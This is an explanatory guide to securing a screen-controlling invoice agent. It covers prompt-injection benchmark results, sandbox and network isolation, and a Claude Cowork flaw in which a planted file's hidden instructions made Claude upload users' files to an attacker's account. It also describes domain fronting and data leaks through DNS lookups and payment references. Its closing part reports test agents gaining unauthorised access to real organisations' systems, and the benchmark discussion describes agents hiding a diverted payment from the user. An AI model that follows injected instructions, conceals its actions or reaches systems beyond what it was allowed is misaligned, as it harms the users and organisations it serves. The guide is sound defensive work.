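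Claude Code works through files and typed commands, so the exercise did not test screen control. The 25 runs also repeated a single prompt, so the 96% applies only to that prompt and does not measure how often employees fall for such emails. But the reason for the failure applies equally to the accounts office, where a clerk who pastes a fraudster's "month-end instructions" into the invoice agent gives those instructions the clerk's own authority.

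After the exercise, staff discussed the working prompt in Anthropic's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read the chat. The prompt was written to reach an agent through a user, but those agents could now encounter it as hostile content in the chat. Anthropic added a traceable string to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Tests on screen-controlling agents

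Researchers usually summarise an injection test with an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. The rate depends heavily on what they count as an attempt and how they choose the attacks.

Liao and colleagues connected a Linux desktop in a virtual machine to copies of three web services: a file-sharing site, a discussion forum and a workplace chat. They gave the agent tasks such as installing a program using advice from one of these services. The attacker could write only where ordinary users can, for example in a forum comment. Nine user tasks, 24 attacker goals and four variations of each pairing gave 864 examples. In the main test, the researchers placed the agent directly on the page with the malicious text, ran each example three times, and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once.

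On that measure, attacks succeeded in 66.2% of examples against GPT-4o and 42.9% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's computer use tool. The rate for Operator, an early screen-controlling agent from OpenAI, was 7.6%. Operator stopped at certain points for a person to confirm, and Liao and colleagues assumed that the person would always catch the attack. When they let Operator continue as if the person were not paying attention, the rate rose to 30.9%.

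Some agents avoided harm because they lacked skill. GPT-4o pursued the attacker's goal in 92.5% of the examples but often failed to complete it. A follow-up test compared agents of increasing skill on 50 examples that had worked especially well against the earlier agents. Each agent had to find its own way to the malicious page. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell for 25 of the 50 and never reached the page in another 15. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to reach it only twice and fell for 38 of 46 (83%). Claude Opus 4.6 also fell for 25 of the 50, but it avoided the other 25 by recognising the attack. The 83% is not comparable with the 42.9% from the full set, because the follow-up used only the most dangerous examples.

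VPI-Bench has 306 test cases on imitations of five familiar services. Just over 70% require an agent with access to the computer's files and commands, and the rest need only a browser. The attacker might want the agent to delete a file, send out private data, or both. Three AI models judged each run by majority vote, and their verdict on whether an attack had succeeded matched human labels 95% of the time. With two Claude models as computer-use agents, Cao and colleagues found these success rates, averaged over three runs:

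| Imitated service | Where the attack appeared | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Pop-up | 4.4% | 31.7% |
| Booking.com | Pop-up | 12.2% | 36.7% |
| BBC News | Pop-up | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Messenger | Chat message | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| Email | Email | 44.9% | 37.2% |

The older model resisted pop-ups much better than its successor, so an operator cannot assume that an upgrade improves security. Both models did badly with messages. Only 7.5% of the cases came from Messenger, but Liao and colleagues also found the highest rates in their workplace chat. They suggest that agents may trust a direct message more than a public comment. Invoices also tend to arrive as messages to the office, from a sender it seems to know.

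Both groups also tried adding a warning about injections to the agent's standing instructions, which would be the easiest defence for an operator. Cao and colleagues saw no significant overall effect, as rates fell for some combinations of model and service and rose for others. When Liao and colleagues tested the warning on their 50 high-risk examples, the rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the unsupervised version of Operator stayed near 50%.

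OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues, covers more of the four sources of harm. It tests deliberate misuse, model misbehaviour and prompt injection on a desktop in a virtual machine. Liao and colleagues consider its reliance on an AI judge a weakness, because an injection could mislead the judge in the same way as the agent. Their own test instead ran a script to check, for example, whether a file had disappeared.

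The choice of judge can noticeably change the measured rate of compromise. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in general, an AI judge counted 19.6% of the attack runs as compromised, compared with 15.4% for a rule-based check.

### Newer models and better attackers

Providers have since replaced GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Operator. The largest of the newer tests is a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, held on the security firm Gray Swan's platform. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Eight of the 41 scenarios involved screen control, with the attack text in places such as a sidebar or an advertisement.

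In those scenarios, 3.13% of attempts succeeded. The rate was 1.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final message. In the accounts office, for example, the agent would divert a payment and then report that all 40 invoices were done.

These rates are hard to apply to a real office. The contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which gave them an advantage over most criminals. But the total number of attempts includes every clumsy first draft, which lowers the rates. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as a measure of security in real deployments.

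A smaller study, *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), ran 793 test episodes in a browser and reached a much more comforting result. None of its 140 multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded, nor did any of its 40 attempts to reproduce well-known attacks from earlier papers. The true success rate of the multi-step attacks could still be above zero. If the attacks were independent, a rate of about 2% would produce no successes in 140 attempts 5% of the time.

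A more serious reason for caution is that the attacks were mostly fixed texts written by hand. An adaptive attacker changes the text after each failure and tries again. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes how earlier researchers used AI-generated variations to defeat twelve popular defences, raising attack success from nearly 0% to over 90%. The paper's own attacker is a group of AI agents that share notes as they search for a text that works. It was tested on simple tool-use tasks without a screen, but the method does not depend on the kind of agent under attack.

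Anthropic's own figures for Sonnet 4.6 show how much this matters. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these success rates for a single attempt in computer use:

| Model | With extended thinking | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.39% |

(With extended thinking, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.) In Anthropic's test, 12% to 14% of single attack attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.6, which had contributed to the browser study's result of 0 out of 140. The tasks and attacks both differed, so the comparison is rough, but an operator who had read only the browser study would have been far too confident. Mythos Preview did much better than either of the other models, but Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release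 generally in April 2026, so an ordinary office could not have switched to it.

The published results for later models are good but cover less of what the invoice agent does. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That would be reassuring for the supplier portal, which runs in a browser, but less so for the payment program, which doesn't. According to Anthropic's summary, Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in its system card, but the summary doesn't give rates.

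Google has published less. Its model card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use lists prompt injection as a risk but gives no attack success rate, and its safety testing section relies on results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from which the computer-use model was built. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the 16.2% in the Gray Swan competition, although Google's extra training for computer use may have changed the newer model's behaviour. Google later built computer use into Gemini 3.5 Flash and said it had trained the model specifically against injection. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* notes that Google gave no published research or attack results to support this claim.

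The attack success rates for OpenAI's models come from outside researchers. The rate was 7.6% for Operator with an attentive supervisor, and no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 in the browser study. Neither test included GPT-6 Astra or the GPT-6.2 models. An office choosing between providers therefore has no common, current test of screen control to compare them with.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

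Even within one provider's results, the attack success rate can vary greatly with the number of attempts considered. In Anthropic's browser tests, an attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered, 1.4% succeeded with Anthropic's improved safeguards and 8.0% succeeded without safeguards. These percentages count each attack separately. If a test instead measures whether the attacker ever succeeds, one success in 100 attempts counts as a breach.

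VentureBeat reports results of this second kind for Claude Opus 4.6 in a screen-controlled system. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and in 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had very few scenarios. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

The best-known figures of this type are for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic reports that attacks on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, which is well above the reported 5–6%.

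Rounding could account for the whole gap. "Roughly 0.1%" might be 0.055% rounded up, and at that rate at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 5.4% of the time.

The attempts are probably not independent, though. Suppose that 92 scenarios in 100 resist every attempt, while in the other eight each attempt has a 1.25% chance of success. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker would have succeeded in about 72% of the eight weak ones, or 5.7% of all scenarios. The total rises more slowly than the simple formula predicts because further attempts on the other 92 always fail. An attacker who learns from failures pushes the total up, and a single overall figure cannot show how much each effect contributed.

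Results for models with higher single-attempt rates show this more clearly, because rounding cannot explain them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the Opus 4.5 figures below, also from a Gray Swan benchmark. The last column is calculated with the formula for independent attempts.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Reported success | If independent |
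|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | 9.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |

The 0.1% for Opus 4.7 comes from Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark that tests tool use, where the model calls other programs through text commands, rather than screen control. Dziemian and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks lists it as covering tool use but neither coding nor computer use. Anthropic calls it a benchmark "for tool use" in the system card for Opus 4.5 and reports computer use under a separate heading. A model's results in one setting are a poor guide to its results in the other. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded almost twice as often in computer use (1.1%) as in tool use (0.6%), while most other models were more vulnerable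 in tool use.

Even a benchmark of screen control would not measure the accounts office's own risk. Nearly all its suppliers are honest, so an office that handles 1,000 invoices a month faces far fewer than 1,000 attacks. The number depends on how attractive and visible the office is to criminals, which no laboratory test measures. An attack that fools the model may still fail if the agent's login does not permit what the attacker wants.

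It is also unclear which column of the table applies to an attacker. The single-attempt rate may understate the risk even if the office receives only one malicious invoice, because the fraudster may have rented access to the same model and rehearsed on a copy of a payment form until something worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A rehearsed invoice's chance of success could therefore be closer to one in two than to one in a thousand.

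## Isolating the machine the agent controls

A malicious invoice that an attacker has tested beforehand might fool the model about half the time, so the accounts office has to plan for an agent that does what the attacker wants. Isolation can limit the damage if the office chooses a strong enough boundary and doesn't weaken it with conveniences such as a shared folder.

### Six boundaries, from weakest to strongest

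Stronger and weaker sandboxes differ mainly in how they use the kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel controls memory, files and devices, and programs request access to them through system calls. When a sandbox uses the host machine's kernel, malicious code inside the sandbox may be able to exploit a kernel bug and take over the host.

| Boundary | What it separates | What stays shared | Start-up and upkeep |
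|---|---|---|---|
| Separate browser profile | Cookies, saved logins, history | Files, other programs, the whole operating system | Seconds; almost no upkeep |
| Ordinary container | Files, running programs, network settings | The host's kernel | Usually seconds; someone rebuilds the image for updates |
| Container with gVisor | The same, plus most direct contact with the kernel | The physical machine and limited access to its kernel | Usually seconds; file work can be much slower |
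| Small virtual machine | A complete system with its own kernel | The physical machine and the software that runs virtual machines | A fraction of a second before the desktop loads; kernel and image need updates |
| Full virtual machine | The same, with a wider choice of operating systems, including Windows | The same | Often a minute or so; a whole operating system to update |
| Separate physical or cloud machine | The agent's machine from the office's own hardware | Any network and accounts the office connects to it | Minutes or longer to set up; hardware or rent |

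A separate browser profile keeps the agent away from the clerk's cookies and saved passwords, but a screen-controlling agent can still click outside the browser and open another program. Some products separate the agent even less. The security company Pluto Security analyzed Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, and found that the agent's browser tabs had their own tab group but used the person's normal Chrome profile, with the same cookies.

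How well a container isolates an agent depends on its settings. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives a sample Docker command that removes special system privileges, runs everything as an ordinary user, makes system files read-only and cuts off the network. The command also limits the container to 2 GB of memory and 100 processes. Anthropic wrote it for agents that run code, and a desktop with a browser would probably need higher limits.

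gVisor, a Google program, adds protection by handling most system calls itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel. Malicious code would first have to break gVisor. According to Anthropic, pure computation runs at about normal speed and simple system calls take about twice as long, but work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for the model may hardly be affected.

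Firecracker runs very small virtual machines. It leaves out most emulated hardware, so it can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, and an attacker has less code to exploit. The desktop and browser still have to load afterwards. Firecracker is mainly for Linux, so the office's Windows payment program would need a full virtual machine.

The order in the table is only a rule of thumb. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation. But Anthropic's deployment guide rates gVisor and virtual machines equally, and warns that a virtual machine is only as safe as the software that runs it and emulates its devices. A virtual machine with access to the office's entire shared drive may protect less than a carefully configured container.

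A cloud desktop is usually a virtual machine too, but an attacker who broke out of it would land on the cloud company's hardware instead of the office's server. Microsoft says creating a Cloud PC pool can take up to 30 minutes, and its preview allows five pools per environment with up to ten machines each. Once a pool exists, customers can keep its machines ready or, as Microsoft suggests, schedule them to reduce the cost of idle ones.

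### Where to put the agent loop

OpenAI's local desktop example runs the agent loop on the host and the desktop in a container. Only the program on the host reads the API key.

This separation matters most when the model writes scripts. Suppose a hidden instruction in an invoice leads the model to write a Python script that searches the machine for keys. If the loop runs in the same environment, the script may find the API key, which the attacker could use to run up charges on the office's account. The script might also change the loop so that it no longer blocks dangerous actions. OpenAI therefore tells developers to run generated code in a disposable container or virtual machine with few privileges, with a security boundary between it and both the program that calls the API and that program's credentials.

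Restricting the script within the same program is not enough. Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, has a module called vm, but it does not create a virtual machine. OpenAI warns that neither this module nor a restricted set of Python variables is a security boundary. The sandbox also has to enforce its own time limit, because OpenAI's sample client stops waiting for a script after 30 seconds, but the script may keep running.

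Anthropic's deployment guide instead puts the whole agent, including the loop, inside the boundary and leaves the key outside. A proxy, which is a program that passes on network requests, adds the key to each call to the model and forwards the call. Because the key never enters the sandbox, code inside cannot steal it, although that code could still send requests through the proxy or tamper with the loop. A screen-controlling agent's loop only has to send actions and receive screenshots, so keeping the loop outside the sandbox seems the better choice.

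### Openings that a desktop adds

OpenAI's local example starts a Linux desktop with a text editor, types a fictional delivery note and checks that the file was saved. The developer can watch and control the desktop through a viewer that has no password. The viewer listens on port 6080 at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. Other computers cannot connect directly, but anyone else using that computer can. OpenAI limits the example to a trusted machine with a single user.

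This is reasonable for a fictional note. But if a developer changed the address so that a colleague could see the desktop, anyone who could reach the port could control it, including the payment program on the invoice agent's machine. For a deployed service, OpenAI calls for authentication in every session, isolated hosts or virtual machines, limits on resources and outbound traffic, and audited cleanup.

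An operator can also leave out the viewer. In another OpenAI recipe, the program on the host sends actions and collects screenshots through Docker's own commands, so the container opens no ports. Microsoft's Cloud PC pools use remote desktop software, but they start the session on the Cloud PC itself, and Microsoft blocks remote desktop traffic on the network that hosts the pool.

Remote desktop software often shares the clipboard between two computers. If the clerk takes over the agent's session to enter a password, something the clerk copied earlier could become available there. Su (2025) announced in *Enhanced security defaults for Windows 365 Cloud PCs* that new Cloud PCs would not share the clipboard, drives, USB devices or printers by default, to reduce data theft and malware. Administrators can turn sharing back on, but one commented that pasting had become unreliable since the change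 and that the recommended override had not fixed it. Su's post predates Microsoft's presentation of its agent version, so a customer should check the settings on its own pool.

Shared folders are another way out of the sandbox. A mount makes a folder on the host appear inside the sandbox. If the mount is read-only, the agent cannot change the files, but it can still read all of them, which may include some the operator has forgotten. Anthropic lists files to leave out, such as cloud credentials, private keys and the .env files in which developers often store passwords. Copying only the files needed for the task into the sandbox avoids much of this problem.

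Environment variables are named settings that a program normally passes to the programs it starts. Developers often store API keys in them, so a browser that the agent loop starts may inherit those keys. OpenAI advises developers to pass the browser an empty set of variables.

Programs send commands to Docker through the Docker socket. Developers sometimes share the socket with a container so that the container can start others. Code with access to the socket could usually start a new container with the host's entire disk attached, which would defeat the isolation. OpenAI tells developers not to mount the socket in its desktop containers.

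### Resetting the machine after each session

Restoring a clean machine after each session removes malware, saved logins and leftover files. Microsoft's *Agent session lifecycle* divides a Windows 365 for Agents session into five phases:

1. Prepare: administrators set up the pool and decide which agents may use it.
2. Acquire: the operator's application asks for a machine and the service reserves one. Repeating the request does not reserve a second machine.
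3. Connect: the agent opens an authenticated channel to software on the machine. A supervisor can use a separate channel to the same session.
4. Act: the agent works on the machine, which no other session can use in the meantime.
5. Release: the service closes the channels, resets the machine and returns it to the pool. If a machine failed its health checks, the service quarantines and replaces it.

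According to Microsoft's *MCP tool overview*, the application reserves and releases the machine, while the agent only operates it. A session has no maximum length. The service ends it after 30 minutes without a request, but any request resets the timer, and Microsoft suggests asking for the screen size as a harmless way to keep a waiting session open. The timeout will therefore end a session whose program has crashed, but the operator would need a separate limit to end one in which the agent keeps clicking the wrong button.

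If a session fails, the reset erases any unsaved work. Microsoft tells developers to save progress elsewhere and continue on a fresh machine. If the session fails after the agent enters the payment for invoice 23 but before the loop records it as done, the next session would start with invoice 23 and could pay the supplier twice. The agent should therefore search the payment program for the invoice number before entering anything.

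A reset may also remove less than a customer expects. PUPUWEB's *Snapshot-based reset for Windows 365 Flex shared Cloud PCs* (2026) reproduces a Microsoft notice about machines that employees share. When a user signed out, the service deleted their files but kept installed programs and other system changes. Microsoft announced that from early July 2026 the machine would instead return to a snapshot, a stored copy of its clean state. The notice does not cover agent machines, which Microsoft says it already resets completely.

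Returning to a snapshot can also undo security updates installed during a session. Nair's *Snapshot-Based Reset for Windows 365 Frontline in Shared Mode* advises administrators of the shared employee machines to turn off Windows Update and rebuild the machines from a newer image when updates are due. If nobody schedules the rebuilds, the office's machine will start each morning with an outdated browser.

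Anything stored outside the machine survives the reset, such as the audit logs Microsoft keeps. OpenAI's container deletes its files when it stops, but screenshots saved on the host remain until someone deletes them, and they could show suppliers' bank details. Pluto Security found that when a user deleted a session, Cowork removed the screenshots but kept detailed logs from its subagents in files that any program on the computer could read.

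An attacker's instructions can also survive a reset of the machine. If the agent keeps notes between sessions and instructions in an invoice cause it to record a false bank account, it will load that note in the next session, even on a clean machine. Anthropic expects this threat to grow as agents keep more information between sessions. Claude Code has a similar problem. A sandboxed session that can edit certain settings files could add commands that run outside the sandbox the next time someone starts the program.

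### How Claude Cowork changed its boundary

Claude Cowork is for people who may not be able to judge whether a command is safe, so Anthropic relied on a virtual machine instead of asking them to approve each command. The virtual machine had its own Linux kernel and could access only the folder the user chose and a settings folder. Login credentials stayed on the host. In the first version, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside it could let a command bypass it.

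Running both the agent loop and code execution inside the virtual machine was secure but fragile, because Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem. Anthropic says the move had minimal effect on security because the code Claude runs is still confined to the virtual machine.

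That seems right for code, but less clearly right for files. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the loop in a local session reads and writes files directly on the host, and the app's permission system controls which folders it can use. A bug in that system could expose files that would have been inaccessible from the virtual machine.

Anthropic describes a pitfall involving symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. Suppose Cowork is allowed to open a folder called Invoices, which contains a link called March that points to the payroll folder. A program that checks the path before following the link would approve "Invoices/March" and then open the payroll files. The program should follow the link first and check where it leads. Cowork also lets users make a folder read-only, allow reading and writing, or allow both but not deletion. The last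 mode might not stop an agent from overwriting a file with nonsense.

Cowork's most important protections are outside the virtual machine. Anthropic says only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if an attacker gained full administrator rights inside the virtual machine. Pluto Security examined the virtual machine and found its main service running with those rights and with several standard restrictions turned off. An operator building its own sandbox should likewise not rely on limits that software inside the sandbox can remove.

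By default, Cowork now runs the loop and the code together in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic destroys the sandbox after the session. On the Pro and Max plans, only tasks that users started on their own computers before 6 October 2026 still run locally.

These sandboxes have never covered screen control. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns that "Computer use has no sandbox between Claude and your applications." Claude clicks and types on the user's real desktop. A cloud session also needs the desktop app on the user's computer to control the screen, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*.

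Cowork asks for permission before using each application, and it blocks some investment and cryptocurrency apps by default. These limits have gaps, because a click in one application can affect another. If Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never gave Claude permission to use it. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening.

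Anthropic strongly advises against using Cowork's screen control to manage financial accounts. If a clerk in an accounts office used it with the office's payment program, Claude would operate that program on the clerk's own desktop. The office might wrongly assume that the program would be inside a sandbox because it had read that Cowork runs in one.

### A machine for the invoice agent

Because the payment program needs Windows, a full virtual machine is the most practical choice, either on an office server or in the cloud. The office could set it up as follows:

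| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Machine | A Windows virtual machine used only by the agent, with the payment program, a browser and a PDF reader |
| Agent loop and API key | On a separate machine that sends actions and receives screenshots |
| Invoices | A read-only folder containing copies of the day's PDFs |
| Progress | A list of finished invoices, which the loop keeps outside the virtual machine |
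| Clipboard, drives, USB devices and printers | Not shared with any other computer |
| Remote viewing | Off, or available only to a supervisor who signs in for each session |
| Payment records | On the office's database server |
| End of each batch | Restore the snapshot and delete screenshots the office no longer needs |
| Updates | Install them on a clean machine and make a new snapshot |

The office should check where the payment records are stored before it turns on resets. A twenty-year-old program may keep them on the same disk as the program, so restoring the snapshot would erase the morning's entries. If the bank had already received those payments, the office would have paid its suppliers but have no record of it.

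A stricter office could open the PDFs on a second disposable machine and give the agent only pictures of the pages. A PDF that exploited a bug in the PDF reader would then infect a machine with no access to the payment program. The agent would still see any malicious instructions printed on the invoice, because it has to read the page.

### What isolation cannot do for an agent that is signed in

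Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that isolation restricts where code runs, not what Claude can read or do with the access a user has granted. Likewise, the invoice agent could pay a fraudster using only the programs, files and login that the office gave it for its normal work, so the virtual machine would not block any step.

Restoring the snapshot would not undo the payment, whether an attack or a mistake caused it, because the record is in a database outside the virtual machine. The provider still receives suppliers' bank details in the screenshots.

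Stronger isolation helps more against attacks that need something outside the agent's machine, such as the payroll files or the API key. Even an isolated machine can leak whatever the agent can read if its outbound traffic is unrestricted. Moving the agent from a virtual machine to a separate physical computer would do almost nothing to prevent a fraudulent payment.

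## Limiting network access

Outbound network control, also called egress control, limits which addresses and services the sandbox may contact. In the accounts office, it can stop suppliers' bank details from leaving if instructions in a malicious invoice lead the agent to send them to a stranger. It also keeps the agent's browser away from most of the web, where it might read more malicious instructions. The limits apply regardless of why the agent attempts a connection, so they work even when a deceived user passes on the instruction, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

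### Starting from no connection

It is safest for the operator to start with a sandbox that has no network connection and add only the access the task needs. Anthropic's sample Docker command cuts off the network, so the container can't connect directly to another machine or look up a website's address. OpenAI's container recipe does the same, so programs on the desktop can exchange data with each other but not with outside sites, other containers or the host's network. In a cloud, the operator can put the machine on a private network with no route to the internet.

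The operator then opens one route, to a proxy that forwards only the requests its rules permit. The proxy should run outside the sandbox, because an agent that could edit the rules could permit any request. With Docker, the container can reach the proxy through a special file that connects it to the host. In a cloud, a firewall can block all outgoing traffic except to the proxy.

Programs usually learn from environment variables that they should use a proxy, but some ignore them, as the fetch function in Node.js does by default. If the machine has ordinary internet access, these programs bypass the proxy, and a script written by the model could do the same by deleting the variables. The operator can enforce use of the proxy by giving the sandbox no other route out, so that programs that ignore the variables fail to connect. An operator that needs one of these programs to work can use a transparent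 proxy, which redirects traffic without relying on the program's settings.

The proxy also needs an allowlist. OpenAI tells developers to permit only the sites the task requires. Exact names are safer than patterns, because a pattern that matches every name ending in example.com would also allow any subdomain where outsiders can publish pages.

Name lookups need their own rule because they can leak data. A computer finds a website by sending the site's name to the domain name system (DNS), which returns a numeric address. Operators may leave lookups open without realizing that each one is an outgoing message. If a script looks up a name that combines stolen data with a domain the attacker owns, the data can reach the attacker's name server without any connection to a website. With an ordinary web proxy, the browser doesn't need to look up names, because it gives them to the proxy, which checks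 the allowlist before doing the lookup. A transparent proxy still requires lookups inside the sandbox, so the operator would have to supply a name server that answers only for permitted names.

### Whether to inspect encrypted traffic

Most websites encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol behind the "https" in web addresses. The browser requests a connection to a named host through the proxy, which cannot read anything the browser sends after that. The proxy can therefore enforce a list of hosts but cannot check what the agent does on them.

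The alternative is a proxy that decrypts each request, checks it, and encrypts it again before sending it on. The difference would matter to the accounts office as follows:

| What the agent's machine sends | Proxy that reads only the host name | Proxy that decrypts |
|---|---|---|
| A request to view an order on the supplier portal | Passes it | Passes it |
| A file upload to the same portal | Passes it | Can block it |
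| A login to the portal with an attacker's account | Passes it | Can block it if the rules name the office's account |
| A request that names an allowed host but goes to another | May pass it | Can compare the two names |
| Stolen data typed into the portal's search box | Passes it | Can block obvious patterns, such as account numbers |

The fourth row describes domain fronting, in which a request has an allowed host name where the proxy can read it and a different one inside the encrypted part. This can work if the same hosting company serves both sites and doesn't reject the mismatch. Anthropic warns that its lightweight sandbox program has this weakness by default, because it relies on the host name that the software inside the sandbox supplies.

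To use a decrypting proxy, the operator has to install its certificate on the agent's machine so that programs there trust it. Some programs accept only their own certificates and will stop working. The portal password and every order also pass through the proxy in readable form, so the office must protect it as carefully as the login. A decrypting proxy is most worthwhile for sites that accept uploads or serve many customers, and adds less for a server that only the office uses.

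### How files left Claude Cowork through an approved address

A flaw in Claude Cowork, which Anthropic learned of from a third party, shows that checking the host name is not always enough. Cowork needed to call Anthropic's API to work, so its allowlist included api.anthropic.com.

The attack began with a malicious file in the folder that the user had shared with Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them through Anthropic's Files API. The proxy let the request through because api.anthropic.com was on its list of allowed destinations, and the user's files ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account.

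The virtual machine had confined Claude to the folder the user chose, and the proxy had applied its rule correctly, but the rule was broader than Anthropic had realised. Anthropic had permitted the address so that Cowork could call the model, and this also permitted uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a grant of capability, because it permits every function the agent can reach at that address.

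Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding another proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. The new proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for the session, so a request with the attacker's key now fails. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address. The sandbox's rules wouldn't apply to such a fetch because it would start from Anthropic's network.

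This proxy runs inside the sandbox, contrary to the usual advice. Anthropic put it there because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by any other customer's program, while the virtual machine can identify where a request came from. However, an attacker who gained administrator rights in the virtual machine could presumably disable the check.

Anthropic also says that its custom proxy failed while the established isolation software held up. An office without security engineers would probably do better to configure an existing proxy, such as Envoy or Squid, than to write one.

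The accounts office can avoid this leak more easily because its agent loop runs on a separate machine. The desktop never has to call the model provider, so the office can leave the provider's API off the desktop's allowlist. But any shared service could cause the same problem. If the office allowed a file-storage site so that the agent could collect invoices there, the agent could also upload files to a stranger's account on that site.

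### Why browsers need longer lists

An allowlist is easy to write for a program that uses one server, but a single webpage may load scripts, fonts and images from a dozen other domains and send the user to another to sign in. If the operator leaves out one of these domains, the page may open without its "Next" button. An agent that works from screenshots may not be able to tell a blocked script from a slow or badly designed page, so it might keep clicking until it reaches its turn limit.

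The operator can find the necessary domains by having a person do the task once through a proxy that records every request. The operator can usually leave out domains used for advertising and visitor tracking. Content delivery networks are harder to handle because they store files for many unrelated websites. The portal may need one script from such a network, but a broad entry for the network could also admit files that an attacker has stored there. The operator will have to revise the list whenever the portal's owner changes how the site works.

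Useful sites tend to accept information from visitors, so an attacker could collect stolen text through a permitted forum or shared document. Blocking file uploads helps only partly, because a web address can itself contain data. An agent could give away a bank account number just by opening a page on the attacker's site whose address contains the number.

An agent that researches new suppliers on the open web would be almost useless with a short allowlist. The operator could instead divide the work between two agents, one that browses freely on a machine with no private data and one that has the data but no open web access. The browsing agent would pass on facts in a fixed format rather than whole pages. Anthropic describes this benefit of subagents but also notes that if the main agent trusts a subagent's report more than it would trust a webpage, instructions hidden in the page can gain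 authority by passing through the report.

### Rules for the invoice agent

The invoice agent visits only one site, so its list of allowed sites can be short. Except where noted in the table, the rules apply to the Windows machine that the agent controls.

| Connection | Rule |
|---|---|
| Agent loop's machine | Accept actions from it and return screenshots; block any new connection from the desktop to it |
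| Supplier portal | Allow the sign-in and order pages through a decrypting proxy; block file uploads and messages |
| Domains that supply the portal's scripts and images | Allow the exact names found in a trial run, for downloads only |
| Payment database | Allow one server on one port |
| Invoices | No connection, because the office copies the PDFs in before the session |
| Name lookups | Leave them to the proxy; give the database a fixed address |
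| Model provider's API | Block from the desktop; allow from the agent loop's machine |
| Software updates | Block during sessions; install on a clean machine |
| Everything else | Block and record the attempt |

These rules would stop the agent from sending files to an unknown website or an attacker's cloud account. They would still allow at least one leak, through payments. A bank transfer has a reference line that the recipient can read, with room for 140 characters in a standard euro transfer. A real supplier could send an invoice with an instruction to put a competitor's latest prices in the reference. The agent would type them into the payment program, and the bank would send them to the supplier with the money.

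No network rule would block this, because the agent's machine would contact only the office's own database. The office would need a separate check on the reference line, such as one that accepts only an invoice number.

### Test environments with too much access

In July and August 2026, Anthropic and a British government institute reported that AI agents had targeted real organisations or people from test environments connected to the internet. Both cases happened during hacking exercises, which testers use to measure how much a model could help an attacker, rather than in a customer's deployment. The agents ran without some of the safeguards that providers apply to released models.

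Anthropic reported on 30 July that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. The earliest of these runs dated from April, and neither company knew about the open connection until the review in July. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

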